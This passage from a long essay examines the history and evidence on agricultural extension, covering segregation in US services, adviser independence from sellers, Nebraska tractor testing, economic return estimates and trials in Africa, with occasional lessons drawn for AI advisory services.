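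Some farmers also use tools they don't trust, including AI. The Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* describes a 2026 survey by an agricultural marketing firm and a market researcher. About 48% of farmers used AI tools at least weekly, but only 24% fully or somewhat trusted the tools' recommendations for their farm business. An advisory service could not take heavy use of a tool, or of its own website, as proof that people trusted the advice.

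### Whom the system failed

Black farmers wanted agents who would work closely with them, and at the end of 1906 J. B. Pierce and T. M. Campbell became the first Black agents. Hampton and Tuskegee, two institutes for Black students, helped arrange their appointments, and the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity, supplied money. By July 1914 the southern programme had 53 Black agents, fewer than one in twenty of its staff.

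The Smith-Lever bill let state legislatures decide which land-grant college would control the new money. Most southern states had separate colleges for white and Black students, so the bill could leave Black farmers without a share. The NAACP's *The Smith-Lever Bill and Other Work*, published in March 1914, recounts how the civil rights organisation fought the clause. The NAACP's attorney drafted an amendment to secure Black farmers a share. He and W. E. B. Du Bois also told senators in a memorandum that Black farmers operated $1.1 billion of farm property, about an eighth of the total. Senator Vardaman led the opposition and argued that Black people themselves wanted the white colleges to distribute the money. The amendment lost by 32 votes to 23.

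The Senate did adopt a weaker amendment, under which the governor and the Secretary of Agriculture would choose the college together. That provision was dropped, and the Act's text, as published by the Senate Agriculture Committee, leaves the choice to the legislature. Some opponents of a guaranteed share had warned that dividing the money might lead to different instruction for white and Black farmers. All 17 states with segregated colleges gave control to the white one, and Black and white farmers still received different instruction.

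The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Equal Opportunity in Farm Programs* (1965) shows how the practices that might have won trust worked for Black farmers after fifty years:

- **Agents.** In 11 southern states Black staff usually worked from separate and worse offices. Some had no telephone or electricity. In Sumter County, Alabama, the white staff were in a federal building and the Black staff were above a pool hall.
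- **Research.** The white land-grant colleges in those states received $11.64 million in federal research allotments in 1964, and the Black colleges received none. White state offices had specialists in 20 to 43 subjects. Outside North Carolina, the Black state staff had no specialists in crops or farm technology.
- **Planning.** Black agents often missed the meetings where white colleagues planned the county's work. In one Louisiana parish, a Black home demonstration worker who arrived during the weekly staff meeting had to come back later.
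- **Clubs.** Thousands of Black children could not take part in national 4-H programmes or compete for the awards.

A Black farmer with a sick crop could therefore get poor advice even from a conscientious local agent, because the agent had no specialist to ask. The Commission found that 92% of Black commercial farms in the South still earned most of their income from cotton, tobacco and peanuts, while slightly under half of white farmers depended on those crops. Between 1935 and 1959 the number of white farmers in the South fell by about 46% and the number of nonwhite farmers by about 67%. Mechanisation and small farms explain part of that difference, and the Commission concluded only that discrimination had speeded the decline.

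The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed segregated services, but staff and habits did not change immediately. Texas Civil Rights Review's *Apartheid in Texas Agriculture* (1996) describes later federal audits that found about a third of the states they examined in substantial breach of the law. One state paid white women agents more than Black women agents who had, on average, ten more years of service.

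Congress also took until 1977, 63 years after Smith-Lever, to write a regular extension grant for the Black 1890 universities into law, and states have often failed to match it. The journalist Annie Ma cites a report that found 61% of these universities did not get their full state match for research and extension between 2010 and 2012 and lost $57 million as a result.

A much larger figure covers the universities as a whole. In September 2023, USDA's *Secretaries of Education, Agriculture Call on Governors to Equitably Fund Land-Grant HBCUs* (2023) announced letters to 16 governors about a funding gap of more than $12 billion between Black land-grant universities and the others in their states. According to CNN (2023), officials calculated what each Black university would have received under equal funding from 1987 to 2020, and the shortfall ranged from $172 million to $2.1 billion per state.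 Only Delaware and Ohio had funded theirs fairly. The figure covers state support for teaching and everything else, so it doesn't measure missing extension work. The letters didn't oblige states to pay, and the National Education Association (2025) describes their contents as suggestions. A follow-up from the U.S. Department of Education (2025) still only recommended that states set up bipartisan legislative bodies to examine the problem.

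Tribal colleges waited even longer, until 1994, and they must compete for extension money, which makes it hard to keep the same agent in a community for years.

### Trust that came through prominent people

Bankers, merchants, lawyers and the larger farmers helped extension reach farmers in the South. Knapp called them an "effective center of influence" and thought them easy to convince. They also had their own reasons to help. A merchant who had lent money against a cotton crop, for example, wanted it to survive. Porter himself was planting 600 acres by 1919. Forty years later, the average southern farm was 249 acres for white operators and 52 for nonwhite ones.

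This approach favoured bigger farms even where race played no part. When an agent asked for the most progressive man in town, people would seldom name a tenant with ten acres. Demonstrators got monthly visits and free supplies, while the smaller farmers who signed up as cooperators got a letter. Agents also found the better-off innovators easier to work with, as the last section described, so they had little reason to correct the pattern.

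Local control gave Black farmers no way to correct unequal service. County officials decided where an agent's office went, and agents picked the advisory committees, so the service was accountable to the people who already ran the county. The Commission found that white southerners had maintained racial differences in aid by using controls meant to make federal farm programmes responsive to local needs. The Federal Extension Service, which might have objected, did not check how many Black people its programmes reached.

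An AI advisory service that began with the chamber of commerce would probably start quickly, as Evans did in Livingston, but it would tend to reach businesses that already belong to the chamber. Comparing the people it advises with those who live and trade in the county would at least reveal the gap. Closing it would take something more like the arrangement of 1906, when Hampton and Tuskegee helped to find agents whom Black farmers wanted to work with. That arrangement depended on a charity's money, and in 1914 the Smith-Lever Act let the states put white colleges in charge. To reach people whom local leaders overlook, a service would have to fund organisations those people already trust and let those organisations decide how to spend the money.

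## How independent of sellers was extension?

County agents earned the same salary whichever seed or spray a farmer bought, and in that sense they had nothing to sell, as advocates of extension often say. Universities and states also tested many of the products on offer. But a private foundation paid more than half the agents in the southern demonstration programme in 1908, and until the 1950s a farm organisation that traded in supplies helped to pay and direct agents across much of the country.

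### Salaries, brand names and trials

A public salary protects an adviser's independence from sellers only while public funding lasts. Arkansas counties once had to raise a minimum sum to keep an agent. In 1937, according to the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service, the state set up a fund for one county agent and one home demonstration agent in every county, and any county money then supplemented it.

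Extension services also tell their staff not to endorse brands. Their bulletins usually carry a notice that naming a product does not imply endorsement, and federal rules bar firms from using the 4-H emblem to suggest that 4-H approves of a product. Such rules help an agent refuse a company that wants a favour. They could also make the agent less useful, because a farmer choosing between two hybrids wants to know which is better.

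University variety trials avoid this problem because an agent can show the farmer a table of yields without giving an opinion. In a typical trial, seed companies choose which varieties to enter and pay a fee for each. University staff plant every variety in several small plots at each site, in random order so that none gets all the good soil, and harvest and weigh them all the same way. The published table gives average yields and the smallest difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If that difference is 8 bushels an acre, a variety that yielded 5 bushels more than another may be no better. The main weakness is that a company can leave out a variety it expects to do badly.

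Fertiliser needed a different check, because a farmer can't see how much nitrogen is in a bag. In the 1850s the chemist Samuel Johnson analysed fertilisers on sale in Connecticut and found some of them nearly worthless. Connecticut opened the first state experiment station in 1875, and testing fertilisers was among its main early tasks. States later required sellers to guarantee the nutrient content on the label. Inspectors still take samples from dealers, and a state laboratory checks them against the guarantee. In Indiana, the state chemist responsible for this works at Purdue, the state's land-grant university.

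### The Nebraska tractor tests

Nobody checked tractors this way in 1916, when Wilmot Crozier, a farmer at Osceola, Nebraska, bought a Ford tractor and found that Henry Ford's company had not made it. The manufacturer had hired a man named Ford to use his name, according to History Nebraska's *Tractor Testing in Nebraska*. The tractor was unreliable, and so was its replacement. Crozier won a seat in the state legislature and drafted a bill to regulate the tractor trade. The bill passed almost unanimously in March 1919.

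The law made the sale of any tractor model in Nebraska depend on a permit. To get one, the maker had to keep parts and a service station in the state and submit the model to the University of Nebraska for testing. Gas Engine Magazine's *The Nebraska Tractor Test Law, 1919-1927* (1970) sets out the routine:

1. The tractor pulled loads for 12 hours, from a third of its rated load up to the full load, to run it in.
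2. Engineers connected it by a belt to a dynamometer, a machine that measures power, and ran it for two hours at its rated load.
3. They varied the load from maximum to nothing, to see how much fuel it burned and how well it held its speed.
4. They ran it on the belt at maximum load for an hour.
5. It pulled its rated load around a half-mile cinder track for ten hours.
6. It made short pulls with heavier and heavier loads until the wheels slipped too much.

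The staff first planned to test tractors by ploughing, until they realised that they might have to plough up the campus and the surrounding land.

A board of university engineers then compared the results with the maker's published claims. If the claims were false, the maker got no permit. Makers could sell a new model under a temporary permit while they waited for its test. Under the present law, a maker whose tractor does not meet the published claims must notify every Nebraskan who bought one, and either modify the tractor or compensate the buyer. The maker may not avoid this by rewriting the advertisement.

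Nebraska published its test results, which was as new as the testing itself. Organisers of earlier tractor competitions had given their results to the trade association and the manufacturers for confidential use. By 1938 anybody could buy a Nebraska report for 5 cents. Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory's *Nebraska Tractor Tests* (1938) explains that each report listed the repairs and adjustments a tractor had needed, and quoted any claim in the maker's literature that seemed excessive. Firms then corrected the claim in new literature.

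The law had some immediate effects. In the first season, makers applied to test 103 models but withdrew 35 before testing. Sjogren (1921) reported in *Nebraska Tractor Tests* that of the 68 that arrived, 39 went through the tests unchanged and the makers altered 29. Between 1920 and 1927 the average tractor's output rose about 30%, from 7.56 to 9.80 horsepower-hours per gallon of fuel. Engineers would surely have improved tractors without the law, so it accounts for only part of this gain.

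The Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory (2020) credits the law with driving out disreputable manufacturers, and says tractors without a successful test became hard to sell in other states too. But the laboratory is judging its own record, and hard times on farms were also putting weak firms out of business. The clearest evidence came in 1971, when the laboratory started measuring noise at farmers' suggestion. Manufacturers began to compete on quietness as soon as the results appeared.

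Manufacturers paid for the tests and sometimes objected to them. In the 1980s they wanted Nebraska to accept results from test stations abroad that followed the codes of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). During a debate in the Nebraska Legislature, a speaker warned that manufacturers would otherwise move the testing site to another state, and the law changed in 1986. By 2003 a test cost about $24,000, and manufacturers backed two bills to end the programme, according to Farm Collector, but neither ended it. A few years later the laboratory's director told the Lawrence Journal-World that some manufacturers now wanted a federal version of the law (*Tractor testing to continue*).

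The state has since narrowed the rule. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 907* (2012), only models of 100 horsepower or more need a permit. Anyone who sells one without a permit must buy it back if the buyer makes a claim within two years. Buyers of smaller models that have no permit lose a sales-tax exemption.

The industry's fees probably did little harm, because the law set the tests in advance and required that the results be made public. A vendor that funds a study by contract can often negotiate both the tests and whether the results are published. A similar law for AI products would work only for claims that somebody can measure. A university could check whether a tool reads 95% of invoices correctly, but not whether it will "transform" a bakery. Testers would also have trouble keeping up with new products. The laboratory's workload rose sharply when emission rules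 led manufacturers to bring out new tractors every three to five years, and AI companies often replace a model within months.

### Who paid the agents

In 1906 the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity, signed an agreement with USDA to extend Seaman Knapp's demonstrations to states the boll weevil had not reached. True reports that by 1908 the Board was paying 85 of the programme's 157 agents. USDA gave these agents a salary of $1 a year, which made them government officials and let them send official mail free.

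The arrangement had a reasonable defence. USDA appointed and fully controlled the agents, and the board was not selling anything to farmers. Its officers had surveyed the South and concluded that farmers there were too poor to support good schools through taxes, so they wanted to raise farm incomes first. Members of Congress still objected to paying public officials from a private fortune, and Congress ended the arrangement in 1914, when Smith-Lever money became available.

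Businesses with more direct interests also contributed. The agent hired in 1911 for Broome County, New York, worked under the Binghamton chamber of commerce, and a railway paid part of the cost. In 1912 Julius Rosenwald, the president of the mail-order firm Sears, Roebuck, offered $1,000 to each of the first hundred counties to hire an agent. A railway or a general retailer gains when farmers have more to ship and spend, whatever they plant, so unlike a seed or fertiliser company, neither had much reason to push a particular product.

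The Broome County office was called a farm bureau. The name spread to county associations of farmers, which raised money for an agent and helped plan the agent's work. Many states would not send an agent to a county until it had such an association, and the Smith-Lever Act let states count private contributions towards matching federal funds. By 1919 the county bureaus had formed state federations and a national one, the American Farm Bureau Federation.

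These federations lobbied and traded. Ohio's federation resolved to contract for bulk supplies for its members and later founded an insurance company. Michigan's federation traded so much that, according to True, it practically forced county agents into commercial work for a time. In such counties, the people who helped pay an agent's salary could also be selling to the farmers he advised.

Other farm organisations and some businesses complained to Congress that a public service was favouring one private group. In January 1921 James Howard, the federation's president, made matters worse by calling the county agent "the strong right arm of the American Farm Bureau Federation" in a New Year's message. A House committee held hearings on the relationship and closed them without a report.

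In April 1921 Howard and True, then director of the federal side of extension, signed a memorandum limiting what agents could do for the bureaus. Agents had to serve every farmer in the county, whether or not the farmer belonged to the bureau. They could not recruit members, collect dues, handle the bureau's money, manage its business or take part in commerce. Bureaus could still pay part of an agent's salary and agree on the plan of work with the college.

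Defenders thought critics had misunderstood what a farm bureau was. C. B. Smith, a federal extension official, called it practically a public institution, because government agents had suggested it as a way to carry research to farmers. Any farmer could join, and local farmers who paid part of the cost had a reason to make the agent useful. These are fair points about the county bureaus of 1915 but less persuasive about a national lobby. *The Farm Bureau*, an Iowa history, describes the members as mainly the more prosperous farmers.

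The memorandum did not end the dispute. In the 1930s agents ran much of the New Deal's farm programme in the counties, and some also helped the bureau recruit. The bureau's membership rose from 163,246 families in 1933 to 444,485 in 1940, though farm incomes were also recovering. In November 1954 the Secretary of Agriculture, Ezra Taft Benson, ordered extension staff not to accept free offices or salary contributions from farm organisations, and not to recruit for them. States then had to rewrite their own laws and contracts, which took longer where state law gave the bureau a formal role in extension. The formal tie had lasted about forty years, roughly the period in which extension earned the reputation its admirers now cite.

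### The research behind the advice

Even an extension agent with no commercial ties depends on what the university has chosen to study. Those choices are the main subject of Jim Hightower's *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times* (1972), written for a campaign group called the Agribusiness Accountability Project. He argued that land-grant universities had spent public money on machines and chemicals for the largest growers and their suppliers, and had neglected small farmers, farmworkers and the rural poor. Even a small grant from a company could steer the work, because the university supplied the staff, land and laboratories.

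The title refers to the Californian tomato harvester that Rogers used as a warning. University of California engineers designed the machine, and a university breeder developed a tomato firm enough to be picked by it without damage. An extension agent could truthfully tell a grower which harvester worked best, but had much less to offer a grower with twenty acres who needed another way to stay in business.

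The universities' supporters answered that the public had gained from cheaper tomatoes, and that growers needed the machine because the United States was ending the programme that brought in seasonal workers from Mexico. The economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler calculated in 1970 that the harvester's benefits were large enough to compensate the displaced workers and still leave a gain. Nobody compensated them, so the calculation is a better defence of the machine than of how the university handled it. Farmworkers' advocates sued the University of California in 1979 and lost on appeal ten years later.

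Industry money has remained important. The campaign group Food & Water Watch calculated in 2012 that private sources supplied nearly a quarter of the funds for agricultural research at land-grant universities. Researchers who take this money reply that firms pay for trials that would not otherwise happen, and that a university can insist on its right to publish. This is a reasonable defense of a single trial, but it doesn't address Hightower's point about the questions no company would pay to study.

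Sellers can also control research through their terms of sale. In 2009, 26 corn-insect scientists told the Environmental Protection Agency that seed companies' licences stopped them from studying genetically modified crops independently. The companies said they had to protect their inventions and make sure people handled the seed properly. Later that year the industry agreed to principles that gave public researchers more freedom. An AI extension service could face the same obstacle if a vendor's contract barred it from publishing test results.

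### Does the adviser's employer matter?

Swiss fruit and wine growers provide some of the best evidence. From about 2011 they faced the spotted-wing drosophila, an invasive fly that damages ripening fruit. No single measure fully controls it, and growers had little experience with it. They could put up nets, remove damaged fruit and adjust the harvest, or they could spray synthetic insecticides.

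Wuepper, Roleff and Finger (2021) used surveys from 2016 to 2018 that asked growers what they did about the fly and where they got their information. Growers could name several sources. *Public and Private Extension Influence Pest-Control Strategies*, in Agrarforschung Schweiz, gives the results for 733 non-organic farms. Growers who used public advice were 9 to 10% more likely to take preventive measures, and growers who used advice from firms that sell pesticides were 8 to 9% more likely to spray synthetic insecticides.

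The researchers controlled for differences such as farm size and specialisation, and judged that hidden differences were unlikely to explain the result. Some doubt remains because growers chose their own advisers. Getting public information took extra effort, such as attending an event or subscribing to a newsletter, and growers who made that effort may already have preferred prevention.

Data from California suggest the opposite. Farmers there use licensed pest control advisers to inspect their fields. Sales advisers work for pesticide dealers, charge nothing for the visit and earn commission. Independent advisers charge a fee per hectare and sell no chemicals. *Conflicts of interest, risk aversion, and pesticide use in California agriculture* (Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer, 2025) linked advisers to the state's compulsory pesticide records for about 592,000 crops grown between 2012 and 2021.

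Farmers with sales advisers used slightly less pesticide than farmers with independent ones. They also used fewer of the newer, patented products, which usually cost more. The researchers compared the two groups in each of the ten most common crops, using three measures of pesticide use. Farmers with sales advisers used more in 3 of the 30 comparisons and less in 11, with no clear difference in the other 16.

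Dealers and advisers said that commission depends on profit and the margins on pesticides are small, and that an adviser who runs up a farmer's costs will lose the farmer and probably the neighbours. The exception was adjuvants, which are additives that help a spray to spread or stick. Sales-advised farmers used more adjuvants per spraying, which fits the explanation about margins, because margins on adjuvants are higher and several dealers sell their own brands. However, the total weight of adjuvant was no greater, so this is only a hint.

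Advisers employed by a single farm had the most distinctive pattern. They were associated with much heavier use of pesticides against insects and diseases, which can break out suddenly, but not against weeds, which can't. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer suggest that these advisers feared losing their jobs after an outbreak. An adviser with nothing to sell may still recommend too much to avoid being blamed for doing too little.

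The Swiss researchers compared public advice with sellers' advice, while the Californian researchers compared two kinds of private adviser and left out government employees. Public advisers in Switzerland may have recommended nets partly because their employers wanted less pesticide in the environment, and ending commissions would not give private consultants the same aim. Neither study measured farmers' profits, so we can't tell from them which farmers got the more profitable advice.

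California also regulates its sellers closely, although a 1971 bill to separate advising from selling failed. A 1975 survey of the state's citrus and cotton growers found that those with sales advisers spent twice as much on pesticides, but the gap was narrowing after the state began to license advisers. Later, smaller surveys in California and studies of pest clinics in China have found little or no difference. Licensing, public records and repeated visits may restrain a seller fairly well. A small firm that buys an AI subscription online usually has none of these protections, so the Swiss result is probably the better guide to vendor-funded training on AI.

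### Selling the service, or separating the seller

Several governments have changed who employs extension advisers. England's state service, ADAS, began to charge for much of its advice in 1987, and the government sold it in 1997. Farmers could then pay an independent agronomist or use a supplier's agronomist, whose advice was often included in the price of the chemicals. Variety trials survived because cereal growers paid for them through a compulsory levy. The government abolished the potato and horticulture levies after growers voted against them in 2021. In the early 2020s, it paid outside organisations to give farmers free business advice while it phased out their old subsidies.

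The Dutch government turned its extension service into a separate organisation in 1990 and reduced the service's subsidy in steps. The researcher Cees Leeuwis argued in 2000 that the resulting market supplied too little advice on environmental problems, and that farmers became less willing to share knowledge once it had a price. Markets tend to undersupply environmental advice because its benefits go largely to people other than the farmer who pays for it.

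New Zealand set up its public advisory service to be independent of sellers, but it went furthest in giving up that independence. It began charging for the service in the late 1980s and in 1995 sold it to Wrightson, a company that supplied farmers with seed and other goods. In the early 2020s the government began to employ regional advisers again.

France took the opposite approach and, from 2021, barred firms that sold pesticides from also advising farmers on using them. Potier and Travert (2023), in *Bilan de la séparation des activités de vente et de conseil*, trace the policy to the Egalim farming and food law, which the government put into effect by ordinance. To renew the certificate that let them buy and use pesticides, farmers had to get periodic "strategic advice" on reducing their use from an adviser who did not sell them.

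The rule was hard to enforce, because a salesman delivering fungicide can always answer a farmer's questions about it. The strategic advice was also an extra cost, and many farmers had not asked for it. Agra's *Séparation vente-conseil* reported that in April 2024 the government asked inspectors how to reform the system in response to the "failure" of its implementation. The government kept its target of halving pesticide use and risk by 2030.

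Parliament then let distributors advise farmers again, through the first article of a law of 11 August 2025, reproduced in Ineris's *Loi n° 2025-794 du 11/08/25* (2025). Farmers no longer need strategic advice to renew their certificates, according to DRAAF Bretagne's *Comprendre la loi Duplomb et ses conséquences sur le Certiphyto*. An order of December 2025, the *Arrêté portant modification des arrêtés du 16 octobre 2020* (2025), removed the separation of selling and advising from the standards that firms must meet for certification. Opponents in the Sénat have introduced a bill in which they argue that the law again confuses selling with advising.

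The law still requires safeguards against conflicts of interest. In 2026 the government told the Assemblée nationale that it was drafting a decree to guarantee the quality and objectivity of advice. When the Ministère de l'Agriculture consulted the public on the decree, seven respondents opposed or regretted the end of the separation between advice and sales. One respondent asked for separate accounts for advice and sales, a ban on funding advice from pesticide margins, and a price for advice that covered its real cost. Another welcomed the change as a return to how things work in the field.

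France's experience is weak evidence against independent advice, because the separation of advice from sales lasted less than five years and farmers had to pay for a service that many did not want. American extension offered farmers free help with problems they brought themselves, and it did not stop salesmen from advising them too.

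## Did extension raise adoption, yields and incomes?

Even an independent adviser may make no difference, because farmers who listened to a county agent might have learned the same things from a neighbour a year later, or might have been better farmers to begin with. Since the 1970s economists have compared farms, districts and states that had more extension with others that had less, and have usually reported large benefits. Later randomised trials, which assign villages or farmers to a service by lot, have found smaller and less consistent benefits.

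### How to put a return on advice

Economists usually express the benefit as an internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which the money spent would have grown into the benefits received. Suppose a state spends $100 on extension this year, and its farmers are $60 better off next year and $60 better off the year after. The rate of return is the r that solves

100 = 60/(1 + r) + 60/(1 + r)²

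which is about 13%. If the whole $120 arrived after 20 years instead, the return would be under 1%. Assumptions about timing therefore matter a great deal.

The $60 is the difficult part, because nobody sees what farmers would have earned without the advice. A common method is to fit an equation to data on many farms or districts:

ln(Y) = a + b ln(X₁) + c ln(X₂) + d ln(E)

Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are inputs such as land and labour, E is the amount of extension, and d is the percentage by which output rises when extension rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. Suppose a state has $1 billion of farm output and spends $10 million on extension. If d is 0.05, spending another $1 million on extension (10% more) raises output by 0.5%, or $5 million. If the gain arrives a year later, the return is 400%. If d is only 0.01, the gain is $1 million and the return is zero. Extension costs so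 little compared with what farms produce that a small error in d can make an investment with no return look like a very profitable one.

*The Economic Impact of Agricultural Extension* (Birkhaeuser, Evenson and Feder, 1989) reviewed 47 studies, 33 of which reported a significant positive effect of extension in at least one version of the analysis. Only a few studies computed a return, and most of those returns were well above what governments usually require of an investment.

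Some of these returns are much less certain than they look. A 1973 study of five regions of Brazil estimated returns of 13%, 42%, 115%, 350% and more than 500%, but the effect of extension was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the last region. In a study of north-west India, the best estimate of the return was over 100%, but the researchers could be 90% sure only that it was more than 15%.

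### Why the estimates run high

Productive farmers tend to want information, so they go to field days and call the agent. Agents in turn like to visit farmers who have more land and are willing to try things. Suppose an agent visits ten farmers who have always harvested 30 bags of maize each and skips ten who have always harvested 20. Comparing the two groups would make the agent's advice appear to add ten bags a farm, even if it had no effect.

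Comparing visited and unvisited farmers can also understate the effect of extension. Visited farmers talk to their neighbours, and if the neighbours copy them, the two groups end up with similar harvests and the advice seems to have had no effect. This is a serious problem because neighbours are most farmers' main source of information. In one Indian district with an intensive extension programme, 46% of the farmers whom agents did not visit regularly named other farmers as their main source, and 13% named extension staff.

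Of the 35 estimates in the review that compared individual farms by their contact with extension, only nine were statistically significant. Because of the two opposite biases, it is hard to say whether the true effects were larger or smaller than the estimates. Researchers can avoid much of this bias by measuring how much extension a whole village or district received. Nine of the ten studies that compared whole regions found a positive effect. But a government may send its agents to the districts with the best soil or irrigation, and those advantages can then be mistaken for effects of extension.

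The effects of extension are also hard to separate from those of research. When an agent tells farmers about a new wheat variety, the breeder deserves part of the credit. Research and extension budgets tend to grow in the same places and years, so it is hard to divide the gains between them statistically. A study that counts the whole gain but only the cost of the agents will overstate what the agents achieved.

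*Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder, 2004) reports median returns of 58% for extension, 49% for research, and 36% for the two combined, from an analysis of 289 studies. If extension alone and research alone really returned those amounts, the combined return should fall somewhere between them. We would expect this pattern if researchers who looked at only one of the two often gave it credit for the other's effects. The pattern does not prove it, though, because the medians come from different sets of studies.

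### American estimates

Jin and Huffman (2016), in *Measuring public agricultural research and extension and estimating their impacts*, used data from 48 states from 1970 to 2004 to estimate yearly returns of 67% for research and over 100% for extension. Huffman (2017), in *Insights on the Impacts of Public Agricultural Research and Extension*, lists these figures alongside two other recent estimates, 21% and 22.7%, both of which combine research and extension.

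Part of the gap comes from different definitions of extension. Only 55% of extension work between 1977 and 1992 concerned agriculture and natural resources, and most of the rest was 4-H, home economics and community development. Jin and Huffman left out these other programs, which seems right for a study of farm productivity because nobody expects them to raise crop yields.

The other big difference is timing. Jin and Huffman assume that half the effect of extension comes in the year the work is done and that the rest fades over the next four years. The lower estimates spread the benefits of research and extension over about 50 years. Huffman argues that extension should work quickly because it mostly helps farmers with immediate decisions. That is plausible for advice on when to spray, but less so for teaching a farmer to keep accounts. The short lag is an assumption based on Huffman's own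 earlier work, and it raises the estimated return.

A return above 100% is also a little suspicious. It would mean that American states could have doubled their money every year by hiring more agents, but passed up the chance for decades. Legislatures do miss good investments, but seldom such large ones for so long. American extension probably paid for itself, but the size of the return is unknown.

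Huffman estimated in 1981 that, in the South's segregated extension service, a day of work by Black staff added less to farm output than a day by white staff. In their 1989 review, Birkhaeuser and colleagues read this as support for the view that southern Black farmers received worse public services. The estimate is also consistent with the Civil Rights Commission's 1965 finding that Black agents had few specialists to consult.

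Goetz and Davlasheridze (2017), in *State-Level Cooperative Extension Spending and Farmer Exits*, asked whether extension keeps farmers in business, as Frazier claims. They used yearly data on the 50 states from 1983 to 2010, when nearly 500,000 more people left farming than entered it. They estimate that without extension, up to 137,700 more farmers would have left, an increase of 28%, or about 100 farmers per state per year.

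Penn State's *Policy options for keeping farmers on the farm*, a summary by the same two researchers, compares extension with farm subsidies. Federal subsidies averaged $6,572 per farm and extension $266. In their model, moving $100 per farmer each year from subsidies to extension and research would have kept another 55,000 people in farming. The researchers assume that states and counties would have raised their own spending to match, so the full cost is more than $100 per farmer.

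The model also links higher subsidies to more farmers leaving, perhaps because farmers used the money to buy out their neighbours. But subsidies may have been largest in states where big grain farms were already absorbing small ones. The estimate for extension has the same weakness. States that spent more on extension may have kept more farmers for other reasons, such as a nearby city where the family could earn a second income.

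### Training and visit

The World Bank promoted a single design for extension, called training and visit, in more than 70 countries between 1975 and 1995. Anderson and Feder describe how it worked. Every two weeks, specialists taught village agents a few messages suited to that point in the season. The agents then visited chosen "contact farmers" on a fixed timetable, and the contact farmers were supposed to pass the messages on to other farmers. Agents were to do nothing but give technical advice, and a chain of supervisors checked that they kept to the schedule. This design needed more staff, so it cost 25 to 40% more than the systems it replaced.

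The best early evidence came from Haryana in northern India, where researchers compared two similar districts on either side of a river, only one of which had the system. Farmers in that district learned faster about nine of ten recommended wheat practices, even if they were not contact farmers. Researchers estimated that after three years, wheat output there was 6 to 7% higher than it would have been without the system. Later studies over longer periods in Pakistan and Kenya found no significant effect.

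In 1993, a study for the World Bank reported very high returns to training and visit (T&V) extension in Kenya. *Reconsidering the evidence on returns to T&V extension in Kenya* (Gautam and Anderson, 1999) reanalysed the same household data, corrected several errors, allowed for differences between regions, and found no evidence of a positive return. Gautam and Anderson could not fully explain the regional differences, and their result does not prove that the system had no effect, but it removed the main reason for believing that it had worked.

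The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999) summarises a new survey of the same Kenyan households. Only 7% of contact farmers, and 2% of all farmers, met an agent at least once a month in their own or a neighbour's field. When the money ran out in 1996, field work was badly disrupted for most of the year, but 60% of the contact farmers did not notice any change. Farmers wanted demonstrations and advice on complicated practices, while agents made home visits with simple messages about maize. Farmers were willing to pay something for extension, though much less than it cost, and they wanted fewer visits than the timetable required.

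The agents had also run out of new advice. Kenya's extension service had one notable success, spreading hybrid maize in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when it had a much better seed to recommend. Agents who have to visit every fortnight need something new to say each time, and research stations do not produce new findings that fast.

Anderson and Feder think that public extension has eight built-in difficulties, most of which training and visit failed to fix:

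- Farmers are numerous, scattered and varied, so agents ration their visits and tend to favour larger farms.
- Advice is worth less when farmers lack credit, supplies or a decent road, and the service controls none of these.
- Researchers usually work for a separate organisation with its own priorities.
- Nobody can easily tell how much of a good harvest is due to advice.
- Managers therefore count visits and spending, and agents do not answer to farmers for the quality of what they say.
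- Politicians get more credit for a bridge or an irrigation scheme.
- Governments give agents other jobs, such as collecting statistics and handling loan forms.
- When budgets shrink, salaries use up most of the money, and agents can no longer afford to travel.

Several of these follow from the fourth. If nobody can show what advice achieved, politicians have little reason to defend its budget, and agents have little reason to give good advice. When the World Bank stopped paying for training and visit, many countries cut their spending back to the old level, and most of the new systems collapsed.

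American extension avoids some of these problems because its specialists work in the universities that do the research, and counties that pay part of an agent's salary can complain. But it has the same trouble showing results. The Texas service, for example, reports millions of teaching contacts, which also count visits rather than results.

### Farmer field schools

Farmer field schools teach groups of 20 to 25 farmers in 9 to 12 half-day sessions over a growing season. Farmers learn to tell harmful insects from those that eat pests, so that they spray only when it is worthwhile. The teaching is demanding and costs a lot per farmer.

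Early accounts of farmer field schools were enthusiastic, but Feder and two colleagues found no significant effect of Indonesia's national programme on yields or pesticide use, either for the farmers who attended or for their neighbours. In the Philippines, graduates passed on little of what they had learned. This makes sense, because a season's practice in observing insects is harder to pass on to a neighbour than simple advice such as "plant early".

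A 2014 systematic review by Hugh Waddington and colleagues found more positive results for farmers who attended field schools. On average, their yields were about 13% higher and their profits about a fifth higher. However, most of the studies did not assign farmers at random, so keen farmers may have been more likely to attend, and the good results came mainly from small pilot projects. The review also found that neighbours gained little. Field schools may therefore be worth their cost for those who attend, but a country cannot count on a few graduates to teach everyone else.

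### Trials of farmers teaching farmers

Training and visit depended on contact farmers. Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu (2017), in *Seeing is believing?*, tested that part of the design in Mozambique. Every village in the trial had contact farmers and the usual extension agents. In randomly chosen villages, the contact farmers also attended a three-day central course on a new way of managing land. Many more of them then used the technique, which suggests that agents had not been teaching it very well. Other farmers in those villages hardly changed their practices.

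*Seeing is Believing?*, an early IFPRI report from the project, reports one exception. Where the contact farmer was a woman, women adopted 10% more of the recommended techniques, and both men and women named her as someone they had learned from. The result was preliminary, but it fits the older American decision to hire home demonstration agents.

BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, asked which farmers make the best teachers. They worked in 168 villages in Malawi, where more than half of the government's extension posts were vacant. Each agent in the study was responsible for about 2,450 households, so an agent making four visits a day, 250 days a year, would need about two and a half years to see each household once. The trial promoted a composting method and pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water. Before the trial, about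 12% of farmers had heard of pit planting, according to J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*.

The researchers randomly divided the villages into three groups. In the first, the government agent taught everyone. In the second, the agent trained one literate, better-off "lead farmer". In the third, the agent trained five "peer farmers", whom the village had picked as ordinary people. In some randomly chosen villages, the teachers were promised a small reward, such as a bag of seed, if their neighbours learned or adopted the method.

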